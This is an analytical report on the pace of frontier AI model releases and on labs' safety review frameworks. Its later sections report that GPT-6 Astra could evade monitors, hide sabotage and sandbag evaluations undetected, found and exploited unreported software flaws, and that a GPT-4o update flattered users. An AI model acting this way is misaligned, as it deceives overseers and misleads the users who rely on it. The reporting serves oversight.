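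In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship text and reasoning models released by seven labs between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026. He counted models launched together as one release and excluded image, video and embedding models. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in 2026. If the gap kept halving every year, a new flagship would arrive daily by 2029.

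Segreto doubts that projection because much of the trend comes from more companies releasing models. In Segreto's figures for 2026, Anthropic releases a model every 29 days and OpenAI every 35. Together they average a release about every 16 days, and each additional lab shortens that interval. When Segreto extrapolates each lab separately, Anthropic reaches daily releases in 2031 and OpenAI in 2033. Even those dates assume that a trend of two or three years will continue for five or more.

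The average gaps for individual labs also pool different model lines. Segreto gives Anthropic an average gap of 116 days in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. Anthropic's own dates reproduce the 2026 figure exactly if Opus, Sonnet and Fable all count as flagships and Mythos Preview is left out. Over the same months, successive Opus models were 56 days apart on average. The 2025 figure requires counting even Haiku 4.5 as a flagship, and without it the average would be 68 days. Segreto's figures therefore measure how often Anthropic launched a model rather than how often it replaced its best one.

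Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) has a larger total of 223 releases from ten labs since June 2018. An AI system generated the page from a public list, the Top Frontier LLMs Release Tracker, and Keenable did not check the result. The list includes labs that Segreto left out, such as Mistral, with 32 releases. It has 63 from OpenAI, 27 from Anthropic and 26 from Google. GovAI counts far more releases, 375 from only four companies over almost the same period.

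In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) used Artificial Analysis's model catalogue and found about 20 releases a month from major labs, with no upward or downward trend between November 2025 and August 2026.

| Count | Labs | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, part of year | 2026 at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segreto | 7 | 8 | 12 | 24 | 23 to 16 July | about 43 |
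| Keenable | 10 | 21 | 55 | 84 | 55 to 31 July | about 94 |
| Tunguz | "major labs" | – | – | – | about 20 a month | about 240 |

Tunguz's rate is more than five times Segreto's, probably because a catalogue of everything tested lists each size and variant of a family separately, while Segreto counts a family launch once. The difference matters only if someone compares a figure from one count with a figure from another.

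The disagreement about the trend matters more. Segreto's count implies growth of nearly 80% from 2025 to 2026, Keenable's implies about 12%, and Tunguz found none within the nine months studied. The most likely explanation is that labs changed which models they present as important. Segreto points out that labs used to save improvements for a large yearly flagship and now ship them as point releases, a switch they can make only once. This switch raises a count of flagships, but a broad count already included many of the smaller updates. Random variation may also contribute, since Segreto's totals are small.

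Release counts also miss some models. Segreto wrote in July that Meta had shipped no frontier language model since Llama 4 in April 2025, and SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) also puts Meta's rate at zero. But Epoch AI's table lists Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, with a score close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

In June, SwiftAlerts charted 44 releases from five labs since early 2023 to test a remark that AI improving itself should make labs ship faster. The chart excludes "point releases" but includes GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. It counts six Anthropic releases in the latest twelve months, while Anthropic's own announcements show ten by the day SwiftAlerts published, including Mythos Preview. SwiftAlerts found that Anthropic's yearly rate roughly tripled and OpenAI's more than doubled, while Google's stayed flat until a burst in spring 2026. Segreto, using a different rule, found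 that the gap between Google's releases widened in 2026.

Both assessments of Google are now out of date. Google released three general-purpose Gemini models in the first half of 2026 and eight more, counting Flash-Lite, between 21 July and 18 November. Those eight releases gave customers fewer than eight additional models to choose from, because some were short-lived. Google replaced 3.7 Flash after 20 days and retired it from its developer tools after 56. Argon will last about two months, since Google will send all requests for it to Carbon from 15 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

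### How long a model stays at the top

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI recorded which model had the highest score at each point from March 2023 to June 2026 and how long it led. GPT-4 led for 352 days. Since then 17 models have led, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days. The Decoder reported the finding in *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* and added that the jumps between leaders have become smaller.

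The seven-week figure is a median for the whole period since early 2024, so it doesn't show whether leads are still getting shorter. Epoch AI's scores for the most recent leaders give a better idea.

| New leader | Date | Score | Days the previous leader had lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.5 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.4 | 42 |
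| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 154.7 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 155.9 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 157.9 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.3 | 49 |

The intervals between changes of leader do not shorten steadily. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, so several of the gains are tiny. GPT-5 Pro, for example, took the lead by half a point, well within the margin of error.

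The same data contain six changes of leader after GPT-5, but only three gains of at least three points. Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to score at least three points above GPT-5, 103 days after it. GPT-5.4 Pro gained at least three more points after another 107 days, and GPT-5.5 Pro did the same 49 days later.

Tunguz applied the same three-point threshold to the Artificial Analysis index, which has a different scale, and found a median of about 3.5 months between steps. The sample starts in November 2025, so the median is based on two or three gaps at most.

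Whether a release counts as a step forward can also depend on the index. Fable 5 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index when it launched, but as of the June data it had never led Epoch AI's index, where it scored 161.0 against 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Keenable used a different index, on which 27 models have taken the lead. The average of the last five gaps between leaders on that index fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, then rose to 28 by July 2026.

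If a release counts as a frontier step only when it beats the previous best score by a fixed margin, the time between steps depends mainly on how fast the best score is rising. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A three-point gain takes about 137 days at the earlier rate and about 73 at the later one. Launching more often doesn't shorten that time unless the models also improve faster, so frontier steps are harder to inflate than release counts.

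### Which claims of acceleration hold up

Labs release models much more often than they did in 2023. The yearly total tripled from 2023 to 2025 under Segreto's narrow counting rule and quadrupled under Keenable's broad one. Individual labs also sped up, so new entrants can't account for all of the increase. Under Segreto's rule, Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 55 days in 2025 to about 25 in 2026, counting through Fable 5.2. The gap between Opus models also fell, but by less.

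The claim that the pace is still doubling every year is much weaker. It depends on counting flagships across several labs, and the two broader counts show little or no growth in 2026. But those counts end in July and August, before Google's autumn releases, so the rate may have picked up since.

Whether a lab seems to be speeding up or falling behind also depends on which models are counted. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' rapid pace. That is true if all of Anthropic's tiers are pooled, but Astra came 56 days after OpenAI's previous top model, while Anthropic took 84 days to replace Fable 5. Similarly, Artificial Analysis headlined its report on Neon by saying that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence". That is true of Google's total output, but the Flash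 line had gone without a release since 2 September.

Frontier steps came faster after 2024 than before on both Epoch AI's index and the one Keenable used. Neither index shows the interval between steps shrinking further in the first half of 2026.

The steps may have changed in size since then. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's index, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November, almost 13 points above GPT-5.5 Pro's score in the June data. Taken at face value, that is a rise of about 23 points a year since April. However, Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models, which can move old scores by a few points. If three of the 13 points came from recalculation, the rate would be about 18 points a year, still somewhat faster than the earlier 15.

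## What sets the pace: training cycles, computing capacity and competition

People usually give four explanations for the faster pace of releases since 2023: shorter training cycles, AI that does part of the engineering, the supply of chips, and competition for customers and investors. Company documents support some of these much better than others.

### New base models and repeated post-training

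Pretraining a large base model is slow partly because it ties up so many chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (October 2025) notes that each GPT generation before GPT-5 had been roughly 100 times larger than the last. Another step of that size would have taken about 10^27 calculations and at least 200,000 chips, probably more, when OpenAI had around 500,000 in total. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in the article that one run would occupy about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, and said this "would be pretty irresponsible" because the company also needed them for experiments and for answering users. OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than to pretrain GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI.

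Even a lab that wants steps of that size can't take them often. Growing a hundredfold every two years would require a tenfold increase in computing capacity each year, which You considers unrealistic. Doing it every three years would require a fivefold increase each year, which might be feasible.

Another round of post-training usually needs fewer chips than training a new base model, and the lab can run several attempts in parallel and release whichever tests best. Releases from one base model can therefore follow each other within weeks.

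The best support for this explanation is the pretraining scores that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. They measure how well a base model predicts the next token, in this case in OpenAI's own code, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. The scores are logarithms. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%.

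In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi found little difference in perplexity between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 within 126 days, so the gains in that series probably came almost entirely from post-training. Similar scores don't prove that the three share a base model, since OpenAI could have pretrained a new network that predicts text about as well. The comparison with GPT-4 is also rough, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens starting with GPT-4o.

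The scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3 in February 2026, and thezvi calls the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap. Several of OpenAI's 2026 releases, including GPT-5.6 Sol, must therefore rest on new pretraining. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, who had OpenAI's permission to use the same test, reported a score of 0.819 for a Microsoft base model and said it was in the same range as Sol's. That score is well below GPT-4's, and so below GPT-5.2's.

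GPT-5.5 may be another. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that it was the result of two years of research and "a beginning point", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*. The Decoder guessed that OpenAI would build a new generation of reasoning models on it, as it had built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o.

It is harder to tell for the other two labs. Google's model cards suggest that recent Flash versions reuse an older base model. Anthropic's Opus 5 has a later data cut-off than Fable 5, which could mean a new base model or only further training on newer text.

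Repeated post-training lets a lab launch every few weeks, but it does not explain why the lab does so instead of saving the improvements for one bigger launch. Better pretraining has not changed OpenAI's schedule. Its base models improved much faster in 2026 than before, but the time between releases of its top models shows no trend. A lab can pretrain its next base model while it is still releasing versions of the last one, so a long pretraining run need not interrupt its launches.

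### AI doing part of the engineering

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. By September the share was over 90%, according to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, which cites the company's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. In the third quarter, Anthropic's engineers each added more than 45 times as much code per day as they had in 2024.

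People still lead much of Anthropic's AI research and development. Anthropic estimates that Claude has led 26% of it since August, although it takes part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

Anthropic told investors that using each version of Claude to help build the next keeps accelerating its development. Its releases have sped up far less than its code output has grown. The average gap between Opus models shrank by about 40% from 2025 to 2026. Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, but the gaps between Opus releases did not keep shrinking over those months. Writing code evidently doesn't take up most of the development time. AI help may also make each release better without making it earlier, which can't be seen from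 release dates.

METR had better evidence, because Anthropic let it see internal data and interview staff. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. Anthropic redacted details of what drives the speedup, partly to avoid showing rivals how to go faster, so outsiders cannot work out how much of it comes from AI.

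OpenAI gives automation less credit. Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in pretraining in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, though AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. AI almost certainly does much of the engineering at these labs, but whether this makes launches happen sooner is still conjecture. Anthropic also warned investors that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In that case, testing would limit the pace.

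### Chips for training and chips for customers

A lab needs chips both to train new models and to run the ones it already sells, so a popular launch can get in the way of the next one. OpenAI ran into this with GPT-6 Astra, which it launched on 3 September. Six days later, OpenAI employee Thibault Sottiaux warned that the company might have to pause new Pro subscriptions, according to Business Today's *OpenAI pauses $200 Pro subscriptions, calls it the ‘smallest step’*.

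Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* that by 11 September OpenAI had stopped selling its $200-a-month plan to new customers, even though it had expanded its computing capacity 9.5-fold since 2023. Existing subscribers kept their access, and the API and cheaper plans stayed open. European businesses were also limited by Astra's lack of an EU data zone, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems*.

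This is good evidence that capacity limits sales, but weaker evidence that it sets release dates. OpenAI launched Astra across its plans before it ran short of capacity, then released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. The shortage may have led OpenAI to release the cheaper models sooner, though this is a guess about its reasons. GPT-6.1 Sol cost less than a quarter as much per task as Astra, so customers who switched to it would probably have freed chips for others.

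Capacity probably matters more over years than over weeks. Labs must book much of it years in advance, before they know how much customers will use. Anthropic has signed agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Computing cost Anthropic 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier. Safety research accounted for only 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week in July, according to Infobae.

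### Whether launches cluster

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The Business Index's *AI's Biggest Labs Are Racing So Fast Buyers Can't Keep Up* (2026) also lists a major release from Meta that week. The companies may have timed their launches against each other, but the close dates alone don't establish this.

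A rough calculation shows how often this would happen if they were not. The three largest labs had 30 launches from 1 January to 5 December 2026, about 48.4 weeks. This counts models launched together once and leaves out Google's Flash-Lite and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. If a lab launches *n* times on random dates in that period, the chance that it launches at least once in a given week is 1 − e^(−n/48.4).

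| Lab | Launches in 2026 | Chance of a launch in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 24% |
| Google | 9 | 17% |
| OpenAI | 8 | 15% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 0.6% chance that all three labs launch in a particular week. But nobody picked the first week of September in advance, and the period contains about 240 overlapping stretches of five working days. The chance that at least one of these stretches includes a launch from every lab is roughly one in two. For stretches of three working days, as in September, the chance is about one in five. Including Meta and other companies would make some coincidence even more likely.

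The cluster of releases in November and December 2025 also looks consistent with chance. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 13 November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November. GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December and Gemini 3 Flash on 17 December. These five launches in two months compare with 5.4 expected at the average rate in 2026. At the slower rate of August to December 2025, about 3.3 would be expected, but five or more would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

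People may remember the releases in these months as closer together than they were. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote in January that "GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in November" had opened up a range of harder coding problems, but GPT-5.2 came out in December.

Thirty launches are too few to rule out that a lab occasionally chose a date because of a rival, so testimony matters more than statistics here. The strongest example is GPT-5.2. In December 2025 the press reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" after Gemini 3 came out, and some reports said that OpenAI had brought GPT-5.2 forward. At the launch, OpenAI's Fidji Simo acknowledged the code red but denied that it was the reason for the date. GPT-5.2 came only 28 days after GPT-5.1, the shortest gap between OpenAI's top models, which fits the reports. The next gap was 84 days. Moving a launch forward shortens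 one gap and lengthens the next, so it can't explain a lasting rise in the number of releases.

The evidence that competition affected release timing is weaker for September. On the day Anthropic released Fable 5.1, OpenAI announced that Astra was coming, but Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* quotes nobody saying that either company moved its date because of the other. OpenAI had already delayed Astra because of its hacking ability, and Anthropic designed Fable 5.1 to address customers' complaints about cost, data sharing and refused requests, so either company could have had its own reasons for being ready that week.

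### Customers and investors

Anthropic's prospectus contains the strongest evidence for a commercial motive. More than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Most customers pay for what they use, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, so they can quickly move their spending to a better model, including a competitor's.

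Cheaper competitors also follow close behind. Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed models by about four months, and the Chinese company Moonshot sells one at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A lab that went a year without a release would be selling a model whose equal its customers could get elsewhere for much less.

But frequent launches do not guarantee sales. Anthropic released four models in the third quarter, yet its quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and to how good Astra was. Two of those three Opus models came out within 60 days of the one before.

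The stock-market listings explain particular release dates less well. Anthropic submitted a draft S-1 on 1 June, eight days before it released Fable 5, and OpenAI submitted one on 8 June. The Next Web argued that quarterly earnings would push both companies to ship faster. Axios reported in early September that Anthropic might publish its prospectus within days, but the company did not publish it until 26 October. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 two weeks later and had listed its shares by late November.

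Anthropic did not speed up across all its tiers, as it should have if the listing had set the pace. The gap between Fable releases shrank, but by 5 December Anthropic had gone 74 days without a new Opus, longer than any gap between Opus releases that ended in 2026. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak, and has kept releasing top models about every ten weeks.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has at times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, and cites the delay of Mythos as one example, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that such choices were costly but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to make them. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that its call for the industry to slow down "does not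 describe our own model development or release timelines". Commercial pressure to keep releasing is therefore documented, but it is speculation that investors changed the timing of any particular launch.

Not all customers welcome the pace. The Business Index wrote in September that buyers could not keep up and that the real deadline pressure fell on whoever had to choose a model. That is one newsletter's opinion, and Anthropic's revenue suggests many customers do switch within months. Some may have little choice, since labs remove old models or leave them at higher prices. Companies that have built software on Claude or Gemini have to retest it each time they switch models.

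## Safety review: which models get one and what it decides

A lab's own safety policy can hold back a launch despite commercial pressure to release. Each of the three labs has published a policy for models that could help cause a catastrophe. These policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Each lab wrote its own policy, judges its own models against it and can change it.

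Strong safeguards also block harmless work, so labs have a reason not to apply the strictest ones to every model. In a reply to critics that thezvi reprinted in October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's biology filters block enough legitimate research that competitors sometimes advertise their looser filters.

| | What starts a review | Who decides | What the decision can hold up |
|---|---|---|---|
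| Anthropic | The calendar, every three to six months, or a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed in public | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Development and release, but Anthropic promises a delay only in narrow circumstances |
| OpenAI | Any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't cover | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | Release at the High level, development as well at the Critical level |
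| Google DeepMind | Tests of its strongest models, with alerts set below each threshold | Internal safety and compliance councils | Release and some internal use; a pause in development is optional |

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to not training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February. For each threshold, version 3.4 (July 2026) lists the measures Anthropic plans to take alone and those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry measures unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

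The policy has four thresholds:

- AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.
- AI that can stand in for the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind.
- AI that a company relies on so heavily, and gives so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.
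- AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate research. For now Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

Anthropic considers the research threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold also counts as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, the doubling is plausibly due largely to automation, and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the speed would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year. Under a change made in July, the threshold is not crossed if AI help only offsets a slowdown from other causes.

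Crossing a threshold does not automatically stop a release. For models past the research threshold, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that case, and Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are as good. Neither promise covers a race against a careless rival, which is the situation that prompted the rewrite. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by the risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve the decision.

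thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and said that the change broke promises people had relied on. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, replies that the company could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company would not follow in practice, but worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

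The critics are right that outsiders now have less to hold Anthropic to, but the old promise may not have been worth much, since Anthropic could rewrite it at any time. The policy is also a poor guide to when Anthropic will hold a model back. None of its four thresholds concerns hacking, yet hacking was the reason Anthropic delayed the Mythos class, its best-known delay of 2026. Amodei says the company waited until it had stronger cyber safeguards.

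### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two levels in each of three categories.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help |
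| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or delivers a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

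Frequent releases alone would not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, because that level depends on how large each improvement is. OpenAI's example of a generation of improvement is the step from o1 to o3, which would take about four weeks at the Critical level.

A review has four steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on the model and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report.
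2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing, such as trials by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, staff set out the planned safeguards, the evidence that they work and the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report.
4. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or changing them. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.

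A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and the 2025 text requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards, provided that it announces the change, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the other company.

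OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its framework sets them for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might resist human control. The company's tests for each level trigger an alert before the model is likely to have reached it. An alert leads to a response plan, which the company's governance councils review.

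If a model has reached a level, Google DeepMind must make a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards reduce the risk enough, before launching the model externally. For automated AI research, it must also do so before large-scale internal use. The response plan may include pausing deployment or further development, but the framework does not automatically halt development, whereas OpenAI's does at the Critical level.

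### One family, one risk level, different safeguards

A cheaper model can be weaker than the flagship and still cross the same risk threshold. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, it treated Sol, Terra and Luna all as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and none as High in self-improvement. In cybersecurity tests, Sol and Terra could find flaws and build parts of an attack, but could not attack well-protected targets from start to finish.

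OpenAI adapted the safeguards to each model. It trained all three to refuse harmful requests. For Sol and Terra, but not Luna, it also added classifiers that read the model's internal signals while it writes an answer and can stop an unsafe one midway. The High label sets a minimum standard for the safeguards, which OpenAI can meet by different means for models of different ability.

OpenAI did not scrutinize Sol, Terra and Luna equally. It reran past ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a model would break its content rules, but only for Sol. Sol's results can't simply stand in for the others', because safety performance does not follow the order of the models' prices. In a test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in search results and tool output, Terra scored 0.946, Sol 0.910 and Luna 0.897.

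### How GPT-6 Astra passed review

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which was still unreleased. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessment, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had rated all its earlier models High or lower in this category.

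The finding changed OpenAI's internal work before it affected any customer. The company moved testing into isolated environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of the model's weights. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new rules. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including in training, with systems that read the model's reasoning and could call in people to stop it.

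On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

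In expert-led sessions, Astra also attacked a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a single file. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. These examples cover only a few systems, while the threshold refers to many, so the classification involved judgement. The Framework allows for that, and the classification in this case was a cautious one.

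A Critical rating required safeguards against two dangers: people who misuse the model, and a model that takes harmful actions nobody asked for.

| Danger | Safeguard | OpenAI's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Training the model to refuse, with stricter limits for accounts it considers risky | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's training); GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% |
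| Misuse | Classifiers and monitoring across conversations | Automated and human attack testing, repeated after each fix |
| Unauthorised actions | Training the model to stay within its permissions | Astra never went for the bait in simulated tests that tempted it to break into surrounding systems; GPT-5.6 Sol did in 56% of them |
| Unauthorised actions | Live monitoring that can stop a task | A system modelled on the one OpenAI uses internally |

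OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, and at first limited its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. The review had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but the highest danger rating did not prevent its release. Under this policy, the rating determines which safeguards a model needs, and a model with adequate safeguards can go on sale.

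It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own Framework. In 2025 it said it expected to update the Framework before any model reached Critical, but was still rewriting it when it released Astra. It also continued some development under tighter controls while it worked out the safeguards. In OpenAI's defence, the Framework requires it to specify a Critical standard, not to publish one. But this left outsiders with no published standard for checking the claim that Astra's safeguards were sufficient.

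The live monitoring can miss misbehavior that a model hides. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage from the monitors. OpenAI's other tests found Astra less likely than Sol to break rules.

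Six days after launch, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not show the model was reliable in all settings. Zero failures in 100 tests, for example, would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 3%. David Robinson, who led the writing of the card, resigned in October. He said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough and that rules would fail without a stronger safety culture, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

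### Models that a launch review can miss

Labs cannot easily test every model from scratch when they release one every few weeks, so reviewers reuse earlier results. Under OpenAI's Framework, a model distilled or fine-tuned from one below the High level ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant jump in ability. For a model above that level, OpenAI can reuse safeguards from earlier launches. Anthropic must do a separate analysis only for a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed publicly. Google judged Gemini 3.6 Flash mostly from the results of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

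The reasoning is that if one model is safe enough, another with the same safeguards and no greater ability is safe enough too. This is sound, but a new model can be weaker overall and still better at one dangerous skill. Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, was less capable than Opus 5 on most of Anthropic's tests, but not all. Older tests may also have understated the abilities of the model used for comparison. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound because people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities.

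Comparing a new model's ability with an earlier model's is even less useful for predicting misbehaviour. OpenAI found GPT-5.6 more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, although this remained rare. Astra was much more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol but better at staying within its permissions. A lab therefore has to test each new model for misbehaviour, even a small one.

A series of small updates can add up to a large change that no single review catches. Anthropic's 2024 policy therefore required a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power and better methods, or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Labs that rely on comparisons can reduce the problem by comparing each new version with the last one they fully tested, rather than the one just before it.

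It is not always clear when a preview model's safety review is due. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model without a model card and said it would publish one at general availability. It published the first card about three weeks after the release, while the model was still a preview. Google has since published cards for other previews, including Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025. Some previews, such as Gemini 3 Pro, never reach general availability, so if Google had waited for that stage, it would never have had to publish a card for that model.

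An update without a new name can escape attention. On 25 April 2025, ten days after OpenAI published its current Framework, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they described harmful plans or delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. It later said that its standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched anyway. It has since promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

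The Framework would probably not have stopped the update even if OpenAI had applied it perfectly. It covers updates only if they could plausibly reach a new threshold, and flattery is not one of its categories. That left only the ordinary launch process, in which OpenAI gave more weight to its measurements than to the testers' doubts. So a model can pass a review for catastrophic risks and still be unfit for release.

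### From launch reviews to periodic reports

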